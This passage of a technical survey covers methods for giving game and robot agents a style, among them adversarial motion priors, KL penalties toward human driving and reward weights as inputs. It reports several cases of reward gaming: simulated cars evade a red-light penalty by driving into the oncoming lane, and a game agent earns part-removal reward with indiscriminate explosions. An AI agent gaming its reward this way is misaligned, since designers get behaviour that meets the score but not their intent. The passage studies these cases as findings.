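The plain mixture changes the agent's behaviour even when the style policy gives all actions similar probabilities, and changes it too little when the style policy gives one action nearly all the probability.

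In the experiments, the entropy-weighted mixture worked best. The original agent, a "ranger", used both close and distant attacks. With the "warrior" style policy it fought at close range, and with the "archer" policy it attacked mostly from a distance, though not as consistently as a real archer agent. With a third style policy, it avoided the loot on the map. The plain mixture failed completely to produce this avoidance, because if the original agent is 90% likely to pick something up, averaging can't bring the probability below 45%. The product rule made the agent avoid loot but disrupted the rest of its behaviour much more.

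The entropy-weighted mixture lost the least task reward in the loot experiment, but it did lose some. The two policies were not trained to work together, so the agent may start one plan and then switch to another. The main advantage is speed, since a style policy took about six hours to train and the original agent took 66. Designers could also add the same style policy to several agents. The evidence on style consists of counts, such as the share of attacks at close range. The warrior and archer demonstrations came from trained agents, not people.

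### Adversarial motion priors

Recordings of an actor may show only how the actor moved, not which forces a physically simulated character should apply at its joints. *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced adversarial motion priors to learn a style from such recordings. This method helped Embark Studios decide to keep the learned robots in *ARC Raiders*.

The discriminator receives two successive poses, with features such as joint angles, speeds and the positions of the hands and feet. It learns to output 1 for movements from the recordings and −1 for movements by the agent. If its output is D, the style reward is

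r_style = max[0, 1 − ¼(D − 1)²]

A discriminator output of 1 gives the agent a style reward of 1, an output of 0 gives 0.75, and an output of −1 gives 0. The agent trains on the weighted sum of this reward and the task reward, and Peng and colleagues gave each a weight of 0.5 in all their tasks. The discriminator also keeps training, so movements it previously misclassified as recorded ones may later receive little reward. If the agent imitated the recordings perfectly, the discriminator's best option would be to output 0 every time. The style reward would then be 0.75, so a designer can't read the reward as a percentage of the style achieved.

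The designer doesn't have to label the recordings or specify when to use each one. In one task, a character had to walk up to a target and punch it. Each recording showed people only walking or only punching, but the character learned to do one after the other.

The choice of recordings strongly affected how well characters did the task. In one task, a simulated human had to move in a given direction at a given speed. A return of 0 is the worst possible and 1 is the best:

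| Recordings | Total length | Target speed | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, jogging and running | 434 s | 1 to 5 m/s | 0.90 |
| Walking only | 230 s | 1 to 5 m/s | 0.46 |
| Running only | 204 s | 1 to 5 m/s | 0.63 |
| Stealthy walk | 137 s | 1 m/s | 0.89 |
| Zombie walk | 18 s | 1 m/s | 0.94 |

Characters trained only on recordings of walking never ran, so they could not reach the higher target speeds. The zombie did well partly because its target speed was always 1 metre per second. On the same tasks, it scored lower than a character trained on the varied recordings, with 0.50 against 0.63 for reaching a location and 0.60 against 0.78 for dribbling a football.

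The method can also miss the style altogether. A character that was supposed to learn a front flip from a recording shuffled forwards instead, which kept it from falling over. Agents given a large and varied set of recordings also tend to show mode collapse, where they imitate only a few recordings and ignore others that might suit the task better.

### Motion priors on humanoid robots

Researchers now use the same idea for humanoid robots. *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses almost the same reward formula, but trains one discriminator for walking and another for getting up after a fall. Each discriminator takes sequences of five states as input. In *Hiking in the Wild* (2026), a robot that learned walking and running together walked fast with long strides instead of running naturally, so the researchers trained each gait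 with its own recordings.

A motion prior can also be too restrictive. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning with Selective Adversarial Motion Prior* (2026) covers walking, climbing stairs, goose-stepping, running and jumping. The prior made walking-type gaits smoother and quicker to learn, but a strong prior can prevent the large movements that running and jumping require.

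A robot can look natural and still fall over when pushed. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ADP*, therefore had the discriminator compare physical quantities, such as contact forces and the motion of the robot's centre of mass, instead of poses. The robot could take a 16.7% stronger push than with the 2021 method and still succeed 80% of the time, and it recovered in about half the time. But the reference motions came from an optimisation program rather than from people, so the results show better stability but give little evidence of whether the robot looks more human.

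The original method has to train a new discriminator for every policy, which requires all the recordings each time. Score-matching motion priors, which Mu and others introduced in 2025, avoid this. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) explains that a network first learns to predict random noise added to recorded motions, then stays fixed while the agent trains. During that training, noise is added to the agent's motions, and the agent earns more reward the better the network predicts it. The network predicts well only on motions like the recorded ones, so the reward encourages the agent to move in a similar way.

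*FMP* (2026) also uses a fixed model and bases the reward on an explicit reference motion that it calculates from the agent's recent movements. A designer can inspect this reference and apply it to only part of the body, for example to make a character move its arms like a zombie but leave its legs free.

### Staying close to a human reference policy

Another way to use demonstrations is to train a reference policy that imitates people and then penalise the agent for departing from it. The agent maximises

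J_R(π) − λ E[KL(τ ‖ π)]

where J_R(π) is the expected task return of its policy π, τ is the reference policy, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and E is the average over the situations the agent encounters. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ:

KL(τ ‖ π) = Σ τ(a) ln[τ(a) / π(a)]

The sum runs over all actions a. Suppose human drivers at a certain junction wait 80% of the time and go 20%. An agent that waits 60% of the time has a divergence of 0.09, and one that waits 20% of the time has a divergence of 0.83. If the agent never waits, the divergence is infinite.

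Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tested this penalty on simulated driving. The task reward was 1 for reaching a destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. An agent trained only on this reward, by driving among copies of itself, drove aggressively and squeezed through narrow gaps. The researchers then trained reference policies on various amounts of human driving, and tested the agents in 10,000 new scenes where the other vehicles followed recorded human routes. They also tested a model that learned mainly by imitation, from 52 days of recordings:

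| | Task reward only | Penalty, 10 min of data | Penalty, 30 min of data | Imitation, 52 days of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| All collisions | 2.7% | 3.9% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Drives completed safely | 96.7% | 94.1% | 96.8% | 65.4% |

With 30 minutes of data, the agent caused a third as many collisions and completed as many drives, though it left the road more often. With only 10 minutes, it completed fewer drives than it did without any human data.

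The agent's driving style also changed. It kept a greater distance from the car in front and gave way at junctions. Its score on a benchmark of realistic driving rose from 0.680 to 0.725, and more human data did not raise it further. The imitation model drove most like people, scoring 0.755, but was much worse at arriving safely. The average drive lasted 64 steps (6.4 seconds) with the penalty and 38 steps (3.8 seconds) without it. Discounting rewarded the faster agent for arriving sooner, whereas people usually just want to arrive on time.

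The recorded vehicles could not react to the agent, so the experiment does not show how people would interact with it. In 200 especially difficult scenes, the agents with the penalty caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) had already used the same kind of penalty with 30 minutes of data, but far less simulated driving.

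Swapping the two policies in the formula changes which departures from human behaviour are penalised most. KL(τ ‖ π) is large if the agent rarely does something that people often do, such as giving way. *SPACeR* (2025), another driving study, uses KL(π ‖ τ), which is large if the agent often does something that people rarely do, such as swerving sharply. A designer who mainly wants to get rid of strange behaviour might prefer the second version.

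*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) applies a similar penalty to game-playing programs that search through possible moves. In the board game *Diplomacy*, the resulting agent predicted people's moves as accurately as pure imitation did and played better.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in what they ask of the designer:

| Method | What the designer provides | Common failure | Effect on the task |
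|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Tens to thousands of choices between clips | The agent learns what looks right in a clip | Depends on whether the task reward stays in place |
| Inverse reinforcement learning with policy fusion | Demonstrations of one habit | The learned reward fits the demonstrations for the wrong reason, or the two policies clash | Usually some loss |
| Adversarial motion prior | Seconds or minutes of recorded movement | The agent copies only some of the recordings | Large loss if the recordings don't suit the task |
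| Reference policy | Recordings of people's actions, about 30 minutes in the driving study | The agent inherits the limits of the reference policy | Little or no loss in the driving study |

An agent is more likely to keep its task performance if the demonstrators were doing the same task. The human drivers were trying to reach their destinations safely, so imitating them rarely hurt the agent's performance. By contrast, the actor who walked like a zombie was not trying to dribble a football, as the agent was. Even when the task is the same, the demonstrator's skill can limit how well the agent performs. *Towards an Autonomous Test Driver* (2024), which trains agents to imitate individual racing drivers, notes that driving like a particular person can conflict with driving the car at its limits.

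Of the options in the table, only comparisons can teach a style that nobody can perform. No person can show a one-legged robot how to do a backflip, and Christiano and colleagues give robots with very non-human bodies as a reason for using comparisons. An animator could draw the movement instead. Peng and colleagues used some hand-animated clips, and trained a simulated *Tyrannosaurus rex* on about ten seconds of motion. But the movement an animator draws may be physically impossible for the character, in which case the agent can only approximate it.

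With all four methods, someone still has to decide how much the style should count, by setting the weight of a reward, the strength λ of a penalty or the rule for fusing policies. Microsoft's automatic scheduler could in principle control the weight of a motion prior, which would prevent an agent trained to walk like a zombie from imitating the walk so closely that it never reaches the ball.

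## Choosing the style after training

A designer who changes the weight of a style reward usually has to retrain the agent to see the effect. The designer can instead train one agent on many different weights, giving it the current weights as an input. After training, a designer or player can set the weights, and the agent adjusts its behaviour at once.

The reward is

r = r_task + Σ θᵢ r_style_i

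The task reward r_task stays the same. Each r_style_i scores one style, and its weight θᵢ is a style parameter. Each training episode starts with newly sampled values for these parameters. The agent receives them along with its other observations, so they are part of the state and ordinary learning algorithms still work. If the agent did not receive them, its expected return would depend only on the average weights, and it would learn a single style.

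Suppose the character that has to get round a wall trains with weights w between 0 and 0.4. Once fully trained, it scrapes along the wall at low weights, takes the central route at medium ones and stands in the open at high ones. The designer can find a suitable weight in minutes by trying a few values, without a separate training run for each. But changing the weight only switches between these three behaviours, and no value produces the 11-second route.

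Training a separate agent for each style is simpler, but the amount of training grows with the number of styles, and every intermediate style needs its own agent. A single agent for all styles avoids this but gets less practice at each style, so it might perform worse.

### CARI, a configurable test player

Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble (2022), in *Configurable Agent With Reward As Input*, compared the two approaches at the game company Ubisoft. They wanted agents that could test a game in many styles before any people played it. They built a turn-based shooting game in which the agent controls three heroes against five enemies for at most ten turns. Their configurable agent, CARI, takes seven weights as input, including one for stabbing an enemy, which ranges from -1 to 3, and one for winning, from 0 to 20.

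The researchers defined six extreme styles and a seventh setting that rewards only winning, then trained a separate agent for each. Every agent, including CARI, trained for 15 hours, so the seven separate agents took 105 hours. Each style was then tested over 500 games:

| Style | Measure of style | Separate agent | CARI | Wins, separate agent | Wins, CARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Stabbings per game | 13.8 | 13.7 | 53% | 45% |
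| Sniper | Shots per game | 12.2 | 12.4 | 77% | 67% |
| Grouped | Distance between heroes | 3.0 | 4.8 | 44% | 72% |
| Scattered | Distance between heroes | 17.9 | 16.6 | 26% | 41% |
| Safe | Health the heroes lost | 63% | 50% | 61% | 88% |
| Damage | Health the enemies lost | 93% | 97% | 75% | 82% |
| Win only | None | – | – | 89% | 92% |

CARI won more often than the separate agents in five of the seven settings and less often in the other two. Its largest gain was in the grouped style, although its heroes stood farther apart than those of the separate agent. In this style, the agent earns reward for keeping its heroes close together at the end of every turn, which gives it a reason to prolong the game. The separate agent drew 38% of its games by running out of turns, while CARI drew 14%. CARI's games were nearly as long, averaging 9.5 turns compared with 9.8, so it collected most of the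 reward for grouping and then won. Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues think it had learned the value of winning from episodes with other weights.

These differences may be partly due to chance, because the researchers trained each agent only once. The separate agents might also have caught up if they had trained for longer than 15 hours.

CARI then played 20,000 games with random weights. Its behaviour changed gradually with the weights, even slightly beyond the ranges used in training. This gradual change matters for testing because most players fall between the extremes. But someone who knows the game still has to choose the ranges and work out which weights produce a particular style.

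### A walking robot with eight settings

Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, trained a four-legged robot to move and turn at speeds that an operator commands. The robot also takes eight style targets as input, instead of weights: body height, body pitch, stance width, stepping frequency, the height of the foot swing, and three timing offsets between pairs of feet. The offsets determine the gait, such as trotting or bounding. If the target body height is 20 centimetres, the robot is penalised in proportion to the square of its deviation from that height.

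A target is easier to interpret than a weight, but it can still conflict with the task. A reward for keeping the left and right feet a fixed distance apart would penalise the robot in fast turns, when its feet have to move sideways relative to each other. Margolis and Agrawal therefore used a formula that adjusts the target position of each foot to the robot's speed and gait. They also combined the rewards in a way that keeps the task worthwhile:

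r = r_task × e^(0.02 r_aux)

where r_aux is the sum of all the penalties and is never positive. The second factor is always above 0, so progress on the task always earns something, however large the penalties are.

The robot trained only on simulated flat ground, but different settings helped it cope with different conditions in the real world. An operator lowered its body to get it under a bar 22 centimetres high, raised its feet for stairs, and widened its stance before someone shoved it. A robot trained without the eight settings could not get under the bar, because it had settled on one body height.

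In simulation, the configurable robot used 24 watts when trotting at one metre per second, while the robot without settings used 35. On ground with platforms up to 16 centimetres high, the configurable robot stayed upright for 88% of the maximum time when trotting, compared with 83% for the robot without settings. As in the SMERL experiments, ways of moving that work about equally well in training can perform differently once conditions change.

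On flat ground, the robot without the settings followed the commanded speeds better than the configurable robot, especially when it had to run and turn fast at the same time. The configurable robot also needed a person to choose its settings.

### Drivers with different priorities

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used random reward weights to fill a driving simulator with varied traffic. Apple's Gigaflow simulator has up to 150 road users in each simulated world, all controlled by copies of the same network. Each has its own reward weights for things like reaching its destination, avoiding collisions, stopping at red lights and accelerating gently. Some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. None can observe the others' weights, so each has to learn to cope with road users whose priorities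 are hidden.

All training and testing took place in simulation. The agents drove 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The resulting policy outperformed the best previous systems on three driving benchmarks. With weights chosen to put safety first for all drivers, it averaged more than three million kilometres between incidents. Lowering the weight for red lights made it more likely to run them.

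*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) measured the effect of such weights on similar agents trained on a map of the Estonian city of Tartu. The penalty for a collision had a weight between 0 and 1. Drivers with a weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions between vehicles, compared with the 19% or so expected if the weight had made no difference. The weight for leaving the road mattered only up to about 0.25, and above that all drivers avoided the edge equally well.

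Raising a weight does not correct a badly written reward. Sisask and colleagues tested their agents with every penalty at its maximum, and some still ran red lights. In the simulator, a red light is a line across the lane that enters the junction, and some cars avoided the penalty by going round the line in the oncoming lane. This manoeuvre accounted for about 16% of the 110 violations the researchers examined. Most of the others occurred because the test defined a violation differently from the training reward.

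Taking weights as input can also reduce performance. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026), agents with three Gigaflow-style weights scored 94.7% for reaching their goals, the lowest of the methods compared, though this was a new implementation and not Apple's own system. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) adds that the approach still requires design work, because someone has to search for a good distribution of weights instead of a good reward.

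### Sony's coachable agents

Capobianco and colleagues tested the idea on two commercial games and a simulated humanoid. Their most detailed experiments used *Horizon Forbidden West*, in which the heroine fights animal-like machines. She has traps, a spear for close combat and six other weapons. The agent receives data from the game engine instead of images and chooses its actions five times a second. Its task reward is mainly a reward for damaging the enemy and a large penalty for dying.

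The agent has 18 style parameters. One rewards melee damage, one rewards using traps, and six reward damage with a particular weapon. Another seven reward damage to an enemy in a particular state, such as burning, and three reward removing a particular type of part from the machine. Setting all the parameters to 0 gives a default style, in which the agent does about three quarters of its damage with the Skykiller, a weapon that throws explosive spikes. A negative weight for the Skykiller gives a style that avoids it, bringing the total to 20.

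In 87% of training episodes, only one style was active, with a weight drawn at random from its range. In 10%, the program drew all 18 weights independently, and in 3% it set them all to 0.

To give the agent more practice at each style, the researchers relabelled its stored experience. Suppose Aloy hits a machine with her spear while the reward weights are set for traps. The hit earns no style reward. But the weights affect only the reward, not how the game responds to an action, so a program can calculate what the same hit would have earned under the melee style. Each time the agent learned from a stored step, it also learned from four copies of that step with newly drawn weights.

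The researchers trained the agent five times, which took about three days per run. They then ran ten battles for each combination of 20 styles, 19 enemies, three places and five training runs, or 57,000 battles in all. The style score is the share of damage that the agent deals in the requested way or, for part removal, the share of the requested parts that it removes:

| Requested style | Style score | Win rate |
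|---|---|---|
| Default | – | nearly 100% |
| Melee | 0.90 | 83% |
| Traps | 0.98 | 92% |
| One of six weapons | 0.98 to 1.00 | 88% to 99% |
| One of seven enemy states | 0.41 to 0.85 | 94% to 99% |
| One of three types of part | 0.37 to 0.60 | 94% to 97% |

The scores for enemy states are lower partly because the agent first has to put the enemy into the right state, and the damage it deals before then does not count.

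### Comparison with specialists

To find out whether learning so many styles held the agent back, Capobianco and colleagues chose five styles with low win rates or low style scores and trained a specialist for each:

| Style | Style score, one agent | Style score, specialist | Wins, one agent | Wins, specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melee | 0.90 | 0.92 | 83% | 86% |
| Traps | 0.98 | 0.99 | 92% | 95% |
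| Icestorm (a weapon) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 88% | 91% |
| Shocked enemies | 0.41 | 0.56 | 99% | 71% |
| Removing canisters | 0.37 | 0.34 | 96% | 65% |

The specialists won slightly more often in the first three styles but far less often in the last two. Capobianco and colleagues suggest that practising other styles can help the agent explore and understand the game. But the specialist for shocked enemies followed its style more closely, which may partly explain its lower win rate. The canister specialist was worse on both measures, which is better evidence that training on several styles can help.

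### Changing the style during a battle or race

As the researchers raised the melee weight, the agent's win rate fell from nearly 100% to 40%. They do not explain why 40% is so much lower than the 83% in the main test, where the weight was already about 95% of its maximum.

The published rewards may explain why the agent keeps using its spear even when it is losing. At the maximum weight, each point of melee damage adds an extra 7.5 to the reward, and dying subtracts 500. About 67 points of melee damage therefore offset a death, and the average machine has 2,747 points of health.

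The agent can also switch styles during a battle, although each training episode used a fixed style. When the requested weapon changed, the agent took an average of 3.5 steps, or 0.7 seconds, to select the new one, and it still won nearly every battle.

In the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*, the user can tell the agent to save tyres or fuel. Saving let the agent go up to 60% longer before a pit stop, but saving as much as possible made each lap 2 to 3 seconds slower. For example, a driver who could go 16 laps instead of ten would lose 32 to 48 seconds over those laps, which is worthwhile only if it avoids a pit stop that would lose more time. The researchers measured this with one car on one track, with tyre wear or fuel use sped up. With a negative weight for saving tyres, the agent learned to drift, sliding through corners on purpose.

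Another pair of parameters sets how much room the agent should leave around other cars. With a smaller sideways margin, it overtook more and won more races but had more collisions. In the earlier work on GT Sophy, the researchers had to settle on one level of aggression before a race, whereas here a user can choose it after training.

The simulated humanoid had to walk with one of three arm poses and a requested step length. It achieved each in about 95% of tests.

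### New enemies and combined styles

The agent coped well with new enemies when it fought them one at a time. It won 88% to 95% of battles against three machines that were not used in training, with style scores of 0.71 to 0.77. One of them, the Dreadwing, can fly, which none of the 19 training enemies could do.

The agent won far less often against two enemies at once. Against a single Thunderjaw, one of the toughest machines, it won 75% of battles, but against a pair it won only 23%. Against the Specter Prime, another machine, its win rate fell from 93% to 33%. The style scores fell much less, from 0.77 to 0.69 for the Thunderjaw and from 0.79 to 0.74 for the Specter Prime, so the agent mostly kept to the requested style.

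The researchers also asked for two styles at once, such as a particular weapon and a burning enemy. The agent had almost never practised such requests, because even when all 18 weights were random, the other 16 were rarely all close to 0. In 15 of 16 compatible combinations, it used the requested weapon or trap more than any other, and in 12 it used the requested type of ammunition more than any other. In the remaining cases, the requested option came second.

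Capobianco and colleagues then changed parts of the method and tested each version against the two most difficult enemies. Without relabelling, both the win rate and the style score fell sharply. With one relabelled copy per step instead of four, the win rate fell less than it did without any relabelling. Drawing all the weights independently in every episode also made the agent much worse, which is unsurprising because the tests used one style at a time.

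More surprisingly, training each style only at the weight used in the test also gave worse results than training it at random weights. Random weights gave the agent less practice at the test weight but more varied experience. A separate technique for balancing the stored experience between styles made almost no difference.

### Removing parts with explosives

The three part-removal styles rewarded the agent for each part that came off a machine, whether it was detached or destroyed. The agent learned to use the Skykiller, whose explosions often remove several parts at once. With this strategy, which Capobianco and colleagues call crude, the agent removed more than twice as many parts as in the other styles, but when asked to remove one type of part, it tended to blow off the others too.

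The agent's behaviour is enough if the designer only wants parts to come off, but not if Aloy is meant to remove a particular part with a careful shot. In that case, the agent has earned the reward without showing the intended style. Rewarding only detached parts, and penalising the removal of the wrong ones, would better match that intention.

The same reward sometimes made the agent too patient. Removing a part could earn much more reward than destroying a weak machine, so the agent seems to have chased some of the weakest machines in search of a perfect shot until time ran out. The agent ran out of time in 57 of 1,140 recorded battles against the Burrower, the weakest machine, and won the rest.

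### Asking for a behaviour instead of a weight

In *UBCL*, Cilan and Özgövde (2026) let the user specify how the agent should behave without having to work out which weights would produce that behaviour. They built a game in which two teams of two collect coins, pick up diamonds near deadly computer-controlled characters, and attack each other. Six numbers between 0 and 1 describe a player's behaviour. Three give the shares of the player's score that come from coins, diamonds and kills. The others measure total score, distance from the teammate and how much of the map the player has visited.

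These six numbers form a behaviour vector b. At the start of each training episode, the program draws a random target vector b*, and the agent then earns reward for moving towards it:

r_t = λ (‖b_{t−1} − b*‖ − ‖b_t − b*‖) / ‖b*‖

‖b_t − b*‖ is the straight-line distance between the agent's current behaviour and the target, and λ is 10. Suppose two numbers describe the behaviour, with targets of 0.6 and 0.8. If both start at 0, the initial distance is 1. When they reach 0.3 and 0.4, the distance is 0.5, and the agent has received a total reward of 5. If its behaviour then moves away from the target, it loses reward. Dividing by ‖b*‖ gives every target the same maximum return. Otherwise, extreme targets would offer more reward, and the agent would favour learning them over moderate ones.

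The formula resembles potential-based shaping, with the potential equal to minus the distance from the target. Without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel in the same way, so the return depends only on how close the agent is to the target at the end. But UBCL has no separate task reward to preserve, and it does not set the final potential to 0. That final potential, which can spoil a shaping reward, is UBCL's whole objective. Winning matters only through the target value for total score, so a user can also ask for an agent that scores badly.

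The agent trained on about 5,500 hours of play, using one consumer graphics card. It generally came close to its targets, and raising the mobility target of an aggressive agent made it roam more. It was most accurate on the score-based targets and least accurate on distance from its teammate, who had a different random target. It also tended to move more than requested, perhaps because an agent that hardly moves cannot meet its other targets.

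Cilan and Özgövde compared UBCL with their own version of CARI and with an agent trained only to maximise its score. Across 1,000 games, UBCL covered a broad range of behaviour, while the score-maximising agent showed little variety. CARI's behaviour was concentrated near the extremes, which fits the way weights work, because a weight can encourage more or less of something but can't set a particular amount. But the comparison favours UBCL, because it measures variety using the same six numbers that UBCL was trained to control.

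Targets are also useful because a program can calculate the same six numbers for a human player. Cilan and Özgövde suggest that an agent could use a player's numbers to stand in for them if they lose connection. CARMI, a successor to CARI, also uses human data to produce styles closer to those of real players.

### Limits on what the user can choose

A user can choose only among styles that someone anticipated and found a way to score. The *Horizon* agent can favour traps or a bow, but it has no parameter for fighting gracefully or sparing a wounded enemy. Adding one would require a new reward and more training. Capobianco and colleagues warn that the controls are reliable only within the ranges the agent has trained on.

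If two requests conflict, the agent follows whichever earns the higher return, which may not be the one the user cares about more. With both weights at their maximum, each point of damage earns an extra reward of 30 with the Icestorm but 0.3 with the Skykiller. A player who chose these settings would seem to want both weapons equally, but the agent would probably use the Icestorm almost all the time.

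The evidence that these agents show the requested styles also comes from measures the researchers wrote themselves. A melee score of 0.90 means 90% of the damage came from the spear. Aloy could achieve this by charging at the enemy, or by hiding for most of the battle and coming out occasionally to stab it. The studies of CARI, Sony's agents and UBCL report no player ratings, although Cilan and Özgövde plan a study with people.
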